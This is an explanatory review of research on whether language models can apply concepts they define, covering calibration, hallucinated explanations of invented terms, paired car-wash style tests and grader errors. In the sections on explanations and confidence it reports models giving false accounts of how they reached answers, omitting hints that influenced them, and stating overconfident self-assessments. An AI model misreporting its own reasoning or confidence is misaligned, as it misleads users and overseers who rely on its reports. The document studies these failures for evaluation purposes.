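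The researchers used the same idea to build a more general test that needs no human graders. The test starts with a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades the answers in new prompts, where it should accept each original answer and reject the altered one.

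In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers.

Those two grandfathers are the great-grandfathers of the people at the reunion. They were brothers, so their parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. First cousins share grandparents and second cousins share great-grandparents, so these two are third cousins. Claude correctly gave that answer but didn't accept it when asked to grade it.

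If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. The test misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and accepts it, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the potemkin rate. It was 0.62 overall, again after doubling, so about 31 per cent of the grades were not the expected ones.

This is a lower bound on mistakes, though, and not every mistake is a misunderstanding. Someone can know what third cousins are and lose count of the generations. The altered answers also make the test harder, because the model has to notice a subtle error in an explanation, which is more difficult than telling a haiku from a poem that was never meant to be one. This may explain why o3-mini almost always agreed with its own examples but scored 0.66 on this second test, a result that puzzled a critic on LessWrong (*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding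 paper*).

### Would people do better?

The LessWrong post also criticises the doubling for making the numbers look worse. Correcting for guesses is reasonable, but it makes classification look like the models' weakest skill, although they made fewer mistakes on it than on generating or editing. The post's table overcorrects by halving all three rates. The researchers had doubled only the classification rate, so the correct figure for both generating and editing is 40 per cent, not the 20 per cent in the post.

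A more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, for example when cramming for an exam. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone, and the models' failures may be more like ours than they seem. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They reply with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they selected those examples for that reason.

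They also simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly to get any credit. This only modestly improved the models' chances of answering ten more questions correctly. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right would manage it only 35 per cent of the time.

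The choice of tasks also matters, because haikus, sonnets, slant rhymes and anapests all depend on how words sound, and language models mostly process written text. A learner of English who knows what a rhyme is might still pair "cough" with "bough". Difficulty with sound can't fully explain the ABAB failure, since GPT-4o seemed to recognise the problem afterwards, but it weakens the claim that no person would fail in this way.

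Questions about biases don't always have a clear right answer. The researchers used the majority view of three psychologists to decide, for example, whether a Reddit post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". DeepSeek-R1 got 41 per cent of the classifications about biases wrong, compared with 9 per cent of those in game theory. Some of the difference may come from reasonable disagreement with the psychologists.

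The study shows that a correct definition from these seven models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. It had no human comparison, so it can't show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. The finding about definitions doesn't depend on how people would have done, and it is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's explanation.

### Newer models

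All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have given the models of 2026 the same test of defining a concept and then using it. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested newer models for self-consistency. It covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts from benchmark questions. Its scale runs in the opposite direction, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

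When the models wrote a valid example and then judged it, they scored 0.89, accepting it about 19 times out of 20. When they wrote an example meant to be invalid, they scored 0.67, agreeing that it was invalid about five times out of six. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and 0.74 on these two tests, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. Reversed to match this scale, the 2025 scores were 0.39 for Claude 3.5 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. The newer scores are much higher, but the 2025 test used different concepts, and o3-mini's reversed score that year was already 0.97.

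In another of their tests, the model changes a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. This is like an altered riddle that the model writes for itself. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is not clearly better than guessing. It may have fallen back on one of the old options, or it may have left a correct option in when it rewrote the question.

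Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models tended to reproduce medical mistakes confirmed by doctors more often, even after allowing for the models' benchmark scores. This is a correlation in one field across ten models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a check that the work is correct.

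The evidence of progress is stronger on tasks that test whether a model can use a concept without asking it to define the concept. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new coloured-grid puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". The model sees three examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3-32B got 10.5 per cent of these right, while Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from the next generation, got 63.5 per cent. Error rates from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can use a concept.

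Even so, no model got all ten grids right on more than 24 per cent of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B would have done so on about 63 per cent if it had either grasped each rule fully or missed it completely, and on about 1 per cent if its successes had been spread at random. In many puzzles, it must have used an approach that worked for some grids but not others. With only one or two grids per puzzle, it would often have appeared to know the rule.

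Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These grouped together mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, and less by the concept the puzzle was meant to test. A model can therefore solve a puzzle about "inside and outside" without necessarily grouping it with other puzzles about the same concept.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

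*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had earlier found a gap between writing something and understanding it. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required choosing from several. On ten of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them.

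GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the other options were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. It also made mistakes about its own writing. In one of its stories, three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about it, GPT-4 said they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed that people can answer such questions about their own stories, but didn't test this assumption.

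Models seem to learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could confirm that a made-up medicine cures a made-up disease before they could name the medicine themselves. After learning a different cure, they named the new one but often confirmed both. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 could recognise some real basketball scores and share prices that they couldn't produce.

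These results are compatible. The 2023 study compared models with people, while Davidson and colleagues compared two abilities within the same model. A model can be better at choosing answers than at writing them and still choose worse than a person does. The tasks also differ. Confirming a cure requires only recognizing a familiar pairing of names, while rejecting a subtly wrong summary requires checking it against a whole article.

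A third kind of gap appears in questions about what people believe. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested small open models on short stories with questions about what a character knows and what the character will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. She can't know this, so she will probably buy it. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.4 per cent of the questions about knowledge right, but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour.

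The model did worse than the 50 per cent it would have got by guessing between the two options, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong one. It may have been giving the usual response to sour milk, which is not to buy it, and ignoring what the shopper knew. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy to 63.2 per cent. The model could evidently work out what the character knew, but often didn't use that information unless it was in the prompt.

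When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama similar questions with their answers, its predictions of behaviour improved about as much as they had with the reminder. But its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

### Teaching a fact by repetition

One possible cause of these gaps is that a definition tends to appear in training data many times in nearly the same words, so a model may learn those words and little else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by teaching invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

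The model trained on each fact in one of two ways. In the first, it trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the second, it trained on 24 different examples, which were rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of a consequence, or contrasts with what people normally expect.

The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and graded each answer twice. The strict grade required the right conclusion, that the container would melt. The lenient grade also accepted an answer that only stated that zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two grades shows how often a model stated the fact without using it to answer the question.

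Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. The result was similar for both model sizes and for two ways of updating the smaller model.

When O'Neill and colleagues increased the repetition of a fact from 24 training steps to 192, the model still did well when asked to state the fact, but did not consistently improve at applying it or combining it with other knowledge.

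Some of the varied examples described consequences of the fact, which could have given them an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore trained a model on 24 varied prompts that only asked it to recall or reword the fact. This reduced the difference between the grades from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so to learn to apply the fact, the model needed to see it in different forms but didn't need worked applications.

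The repeated sentence may have become a common answer on a small scale. After repetition, slightly more than a quarter of the models' answers stated the fact without answering the question. This is consistent with models defining a concept well but using it badly. But the experiment taught single facts to small models that had finished their main training, and most of the facts contradicted what the models already knew. In pre-training, a model sees haikus as well as definitions of them, so repetition can't fully explain its mistakes with haikus.

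O'Neill and colleagues also taught the smaller model twenty facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one sentence, the model could answer only 1 per cent of the questions about the earlier facts at the end, compared with 46 per cent when they used varied examples. Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while changing how they had taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Varied examples may help partly because they change the model's weights less than repeating one sentence does.

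When the model could no longer use a fact at all, more than two thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. But it had kept a trace of the original fact. The original statement was still much more probable than before the model learned it, with a median of 69 per cent of the initial increase remaining.

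## Whether a model can tell that it does not understand

A model that can define a concept but can't apply it would do less harm if it warned people. Models comment on their own abilities when they write "I understand", state how confident they are, decline to answer, or explain something in a tone that implies knowledge. But the same model generates these comments, so they can be common answers too. For example, "I understand" is a usual reply to instructions, and fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly. Such a comment is useful only if the model makes it more often when it is true than when it is false.

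### Explaining things that don't exist

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the best-known example, "You can't lick a badger twice", which Google said means that you can't trick someone a second time. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation too. A reporter for Android Authority got explanations of other invented phrases, even though Google also said it found no results for the exact wording.

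The badger answer is quite good as an interpretation, and a person might well offer the same one. The mistake was to present the saying as an established one. Nearly everyone who asks what a saying means has a real one in mind, so an explanation is the common answer to that kind of question.

People shared these examples because they were funny, so they don't show how often models make the mistake. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured this with 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real ones to make these, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A reply counted as an error unless the model declined in some way, for example by expressing doubt or asking for context. The table gives the error rates of some of the 23 models they tested on a sample of the invented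 terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely failed when asked whether a term existed, but when asked what a term meant, it explained about two in five. Some of those explanations may have been sensible. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would be. But the words alone don't reveal a date or a place, and the model still supplied these much more often than it confirmed that a term existed.

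The low error rates in the first column don't prove that the models recognised the terms as unfamiliar. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tested models on invented Persian idioms. Most were nearly perfect when asked "Is this real?" but did much worse when asked "Is this fake?" A model that tends to answer "no" to both questions would produce this pattern.

Llama 3.1 8B had low error rates, but it also declined relatively often when Jung and Gonen asked about real things. A model that declines can still give false information about something else in the same reply, as happened in 11 of the 64 such replies they read.

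### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. By default, a group of internal signals pushes the model towards replying that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other signals suppress this default and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger the suppression, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers artificially switched on the signals for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

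The weakness of this mechanism is that it responds to the person's name rather than to the fact requested. A name can be familiar enough to suppress the default even if the model knows almost nothing else about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model recognised his name but fell back on a common answer, a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When the researchers suppressed the signals for a known answer strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

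*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also found internal directions that detect whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Neither study gives a complete account. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model.

Familiar names may also distort a model's confidence. In the multiple-choice tests in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' average confidence was about 54 to 59 per cent whether they chose an obscure name or a popular one. Their accuracy, however, was 45 per cent for the least popular choices and 3 per cent for the most popular. The 3 per cent depends on how often the test used popular names as wrong options, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions. Even so, the models' confidence should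 have fallen with their accuracy.

### Calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states a confidence of 80 per cent for each. If it is well calibrated, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A difference of a few answers isn't evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would often get 76 or 84 right.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help us find its wrong answers. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always states 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose another model states 100 per cent for 50 answers, which are all right, and 60 per cent for another 50, of which 30 are right. It is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but we can use its confidence to decide which half to check. The Brier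 score reflects this difference. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.12.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88 per cent and were right 79 per cent of the time. In one set, the model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. When it had to be within 20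 years, average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent.

Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy did. The reasoning models adjusted much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others.

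Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Picking at random and stating 25 per cent confidence every time would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the best scores partly reflect how many questions those models got right.

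### Confidence on rare material

If a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy, its confidence should be most misleading on obscure subjects. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend films, local businesses and toys, and checked whether the items were in large catalogues. The catalogues contained 97 to 99 per cent of the films but only 39 to 51 per cent of the toys, many of which have obscure product names. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 per cent throughout, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

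Ravikumar suggests that the models may have used the number to rate how good each recommendation was, rather than how likely the item was to be in the catalogue. That would explain why the number barely changed, but a user who read it as the chance that a toy exists would still be misled.

A model's confidence scores can be far too high and still tend to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that when a model with 32 billion parameters diagnosed rare diseases, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 42 points on the less rare diseases to 73 on the rarest. Yet on the rarest diseases, a right answer had about a 90 per cent chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one. This ranking was of limited practical use because so few answers were right. Among the tenth of the rarest cases where the models in the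 study were most confident, only 2 to 18 per cent of the diagnoses were correct.

A model's confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on very difficult biomedical questions, a right answer was hardly more likely than a wrong one to get the higher confidence.

Some of the missing information may be inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal estimate of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. This estimate is much like the counts in Garcia's experiment that never reached the output. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration, but most users of commercial models can't do this.

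### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model's stated probability might also be unrelated to what the model then does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the models answered three questions about probability and made 13 decisions.

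Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent, or to act as if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Or it might be offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. At a probability of 20 per cent, the bet has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so a consistent model should accept it only above that probability.

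Smolin and Wilder estimated a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's replies, and used it to predict the rest of its replies. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other replies combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet.

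So a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to what it will decide, at least in one-off decisions like these. But the model can still be wrong. For example, it may give a high probability that the cowboy's horse is called Friday, bet on that answer and lose.

The stated probability also depends on what the model has just written. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. It is therefore better to ask a model for its confidence during the conversation that produced the answer than in a new one.

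### Explanations and written reasoning

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude gave the common schoolbook explanation, that it carried the 1.

Changing the prompt is a way to test such accounts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example in which Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code:

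floor(random × max) + min

With max = 10 and min = 2, this code returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the two values a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names evidently suggested the usual meaning of maximum and minimum, which the code doesn't follow.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave models questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. When Qwen3.5-397B had to explain its answers, it was right about the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 64 per cent of the time when it read the same conversations. In another experiment, the researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a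 prompt would affect a model's replies. After the same training, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

The models gave these explanations after answering, with reasoning mode off. Reasoning written before an answer can also omit what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. So if a model's written steps never mention the original version of an altered riddle, that is only weak evidence that the original had no influence.

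### When a self-report counts as evidence

A model's self-report becomes evidence once someone has measured its accuracy on similar material. Suppose a hospital wants a model's opinion on rare diseases. It could collect a few hundred confirmed cases of similar rarity, run the same model and prompt it would use in practice, and compare the model's stated confidence with how often its diagnoses are right. If diagnoses given at 90 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time, doctors should read 90 as 60. Testing the model on common diseases wouldn't be enough, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can grow or even reverse when the material changes.

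The same applies to "I understand", which an evaluator can test by comparing how often the model succeeds after writing it with how often it succeeds after expressing doubt. If the model writes "I understand" before every task, the phrase does not help predict which tasks the model will get right.

For very obscure subjects, there may be too few questions with known answers. Questions about invented terms can partly make up for this, because the right response is always to express doubt. In Jung and Gonen's experiments, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real things, and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. The test should also include real terms, because otherwise a model that declines every question would get a perfect score.

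## Paired and repeated tests

If all the questions in a reasoning test call for the same kind of answer, a model can do well just by favouring that answer, as it can on a test made up only of invented terms.

In February 2026, people started asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Many models recommended walking, which is the common answer for short distances.

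*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may say "drive" without recognizing that the car has to be at the car wash. The model may instead have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To find out, we can ask the same model about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. If it said "drive" earlier because the car had to be there, it should now say "walk", whereas a model that always says "drive" will say it again.

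Models sometimes give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the original question once, and 11 correctly said "drive". One of these was Perplexity's Sonar, which argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In ten more runs, Sonar made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Only five of the 53 models said "drive" in all ten runs. The question isn't trivial for people either, since 71.5 per cent of 10,000 people chose driving.

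The original wording is probably no longer a useful test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models have since learned the example from the web. "Drive" may now be the common answer to this question. A model that has memorised that answer could still get the gift card question wrong, so the gift card question is still useful.

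### Selectivity

Li and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the more demanding answer, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies. Let p_R be how often it chooses the same answer after a small change has removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, although it answers every car-wash question correctly. A model that says "drive" only when the car is needed scores 1. The balanced score puts this on the scale of ordinary accuracy by averaging the share of correct answers in the two versions:

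balanced score = (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2 = (1 + S)/2

On the 100 pairs of questions that Li and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82 and its balanced score 0.91. The model would have scored 100 per cent on a test with only the first half of each pair.

Ordinary accuracy, p_A, exceeds the balanced score by (p_R − (1 − p_A))/2. It is therefore too high whenever a model applies a requirement that is absent more often than it overlooks one that is present.

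### Varying the distance

To see how the requirement affects a decision, Li and colleagues measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" in seven open models. They varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but driving to the car wash is right at any distance.

In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as for coffee, but from a lower starting point. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. If the need for the car alone had determined the answer, the log-odds of walking to the car wash would have been below zero at every distance and would not have changed with distance.

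Qwen3-32B, for example, had log-odds of 8.4 (about 4,400 to 1) for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 (about 130 to 1) for walking to a car wash at the same distance. The purpose of the trip clearly affected the odds, but far too little to change the answer. The model first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which a prior and evidence add up in log-odds and the larger one determines the answer.

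Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Its preference for walking also fell with distance, but it was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, with log-odds of 0.9, so a small shift was enough to make the model favour driving to the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, which also asked for a reason, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs, so its success depended on the format.

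Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities of the two answers, so the models had no chance to reason before answering. The correlations also miss some variation, because two curves can correlate perfectly even if one is much flatter. In Qwen3-8B, the log-odds for the two destinations differed by 8.8 at 10 metres but by only 4.9 on average. For this model, the requirement mattered more at short distances, so it flattened the curve somewhat as well as lowering it.

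### One hundred pairs

The companies behind the strongest models mostly don't reveal such probabilities, so the 100 pairs need only ordinary replies. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry, which changes the better choice. Other pairs involve a shop that doesn't offer a service, or an office that is closed.

Claude drafted the questions, but people decided which to keep. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. Two more people had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The researchers finalized each batch before testing any models on it. They asked each of ten models every question seven times, with two answer options. The table gives some of the results.

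| | Demanding answer, requirement applies | Demanding answer, requirement removed | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 0.705 |
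| People | 96% | 10% | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied requirements that were absent more often than they overlooked real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they all did. The balanced score also changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first when only the first column counted but fourth on the balanced score, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals for selectivity overlap, running from 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

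Nine of the ten models were less selective than the people. But the human scores come from the same judgements that the researchers used to select the pairs. They dropped any question on which fewer than four of the five people agreed, which guaranteed people a high score. A new group of people would probably do somewhat worse, so the small gaps between people and the best models aren't good evidence that people are more selective.

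Selectivity also gives equal weight to two mistakes with different consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, while someone who drives there for a gift card only goes to unnecessary trouble. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving, but the two mistakes are equally informative about whether the model uses the relevant fact.

The models applied unstated requirements about equally often for every kind except those that resemble the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. They mostly overlooked these. GPT-5.4 answered such questions correctly in 47 per cent of its replies, although it was right every time about the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" 46 per cent of the time on average.

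### Prompts that seemed to help

Several researchers have tried to fix the car-wash mistake by changing the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. The model said "drive" in 17 of 20 runs with these instructions, but recommended walking in all 20 runs without them. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in those 17 runs, and as getting the person there in the other three.

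Those descriptions are some evidence that the model took the car into account. But Jo never asked a version where walking is right, so we can't tell whether the prompt also made the model say "drive" when there was no need. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), didn't include such a version either. It reports that the same instructions produced the right answer in 100 out of 100 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30 per cent of runs when they were part of a longer prompt.

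In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger set of 1,145 trick questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. They report that short additions to the prompt substantially reduced the problem. But this test has the same limitation, because every question contains a trap and a prompt that made a model object to everything would look like an improvement.

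Li and colleagues used their pairs to test three such prompts on four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance could explain. That was telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal, which raised its selectivity by 0.04.

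A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed when the requirement applied, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began applying requirements that weren't there. A test without the second half of each pair would not have shown this drop.

The prompt to list conditions had mixed effects on GPT-5.4. It lowered the model's selectivity on the pairs by 0.04. On HOB, an earlier set of 500 questions by the same researchers, it raised the share that the model answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved on HOB both when the requirement applied (from 71.8 to 82.4 per cent) and when it didn't (from 58.9 to 70.9), so the prompt did more than make the model cautious. More caution alone would have raised the first figure and lowered the second.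 The two tests differ in format and grading, so it isn't clear why the prompt's effects differed.

### A grader that marked correct answers wrong

A simple program could read each model's choice of A or B on the 100 pairs. Free-form answers usually need a grader, often another language model. Evaluators may tell the grader what a question is meant to test, but this can cause serious grading errors with paired questions.

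Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a sample of 480 replies to grade, along with a description of the hidden requirement from the original version of each question. GPT-5.4 made no errors where the requirement still applied, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where the requirement no longer applied. For example, if the description says that a drive-through requires a vehicle, the grader may mark an answer wrong for not including a vehicle, even when the new question no longer involves one.

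When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it agreed with the program in all 480 cases, so the mistake came from the instructions. A test with those instructions would have made selective models appear to ignore the change. HOB's own grader received a note whenever no requirement applied, so it may not have made the same mistake.

### Four versions and sixteen replies

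A paired test shows whether an answer depends on the right fact. It is weaker evidence of whether the model will still be right when the names, layout or wording change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill. In one family, the model sees words in coloured letters and has to name the colour of the second letter in each word. In one variant, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and in another, the colours of the vowels.

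They tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average score for whole families was 85.8 per cent. This score is the share of families in which a model answered each of the four versions correctly four times, making sixteen correct replies in all.

Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six replies to each prompt. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four replies picked at random are all correct is

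C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This gives 1 if all six replies are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of these numbers for its four prompts. A single wrong reply out of 24 therefore lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

How to interpret the drop depends on the definition. Suppose a model has an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each reply right. It would get all sixteen replies right with a probability of 0.97^16, or about 0.61. The best models did far better than that, so their mistakes can't be independent. If the definition required only one correct reply to each of four versions, the probability would be 0.97^4, or about 0.89. That is close to 85.8 per cent, so occasional random slips could explain nearly the whole drop.

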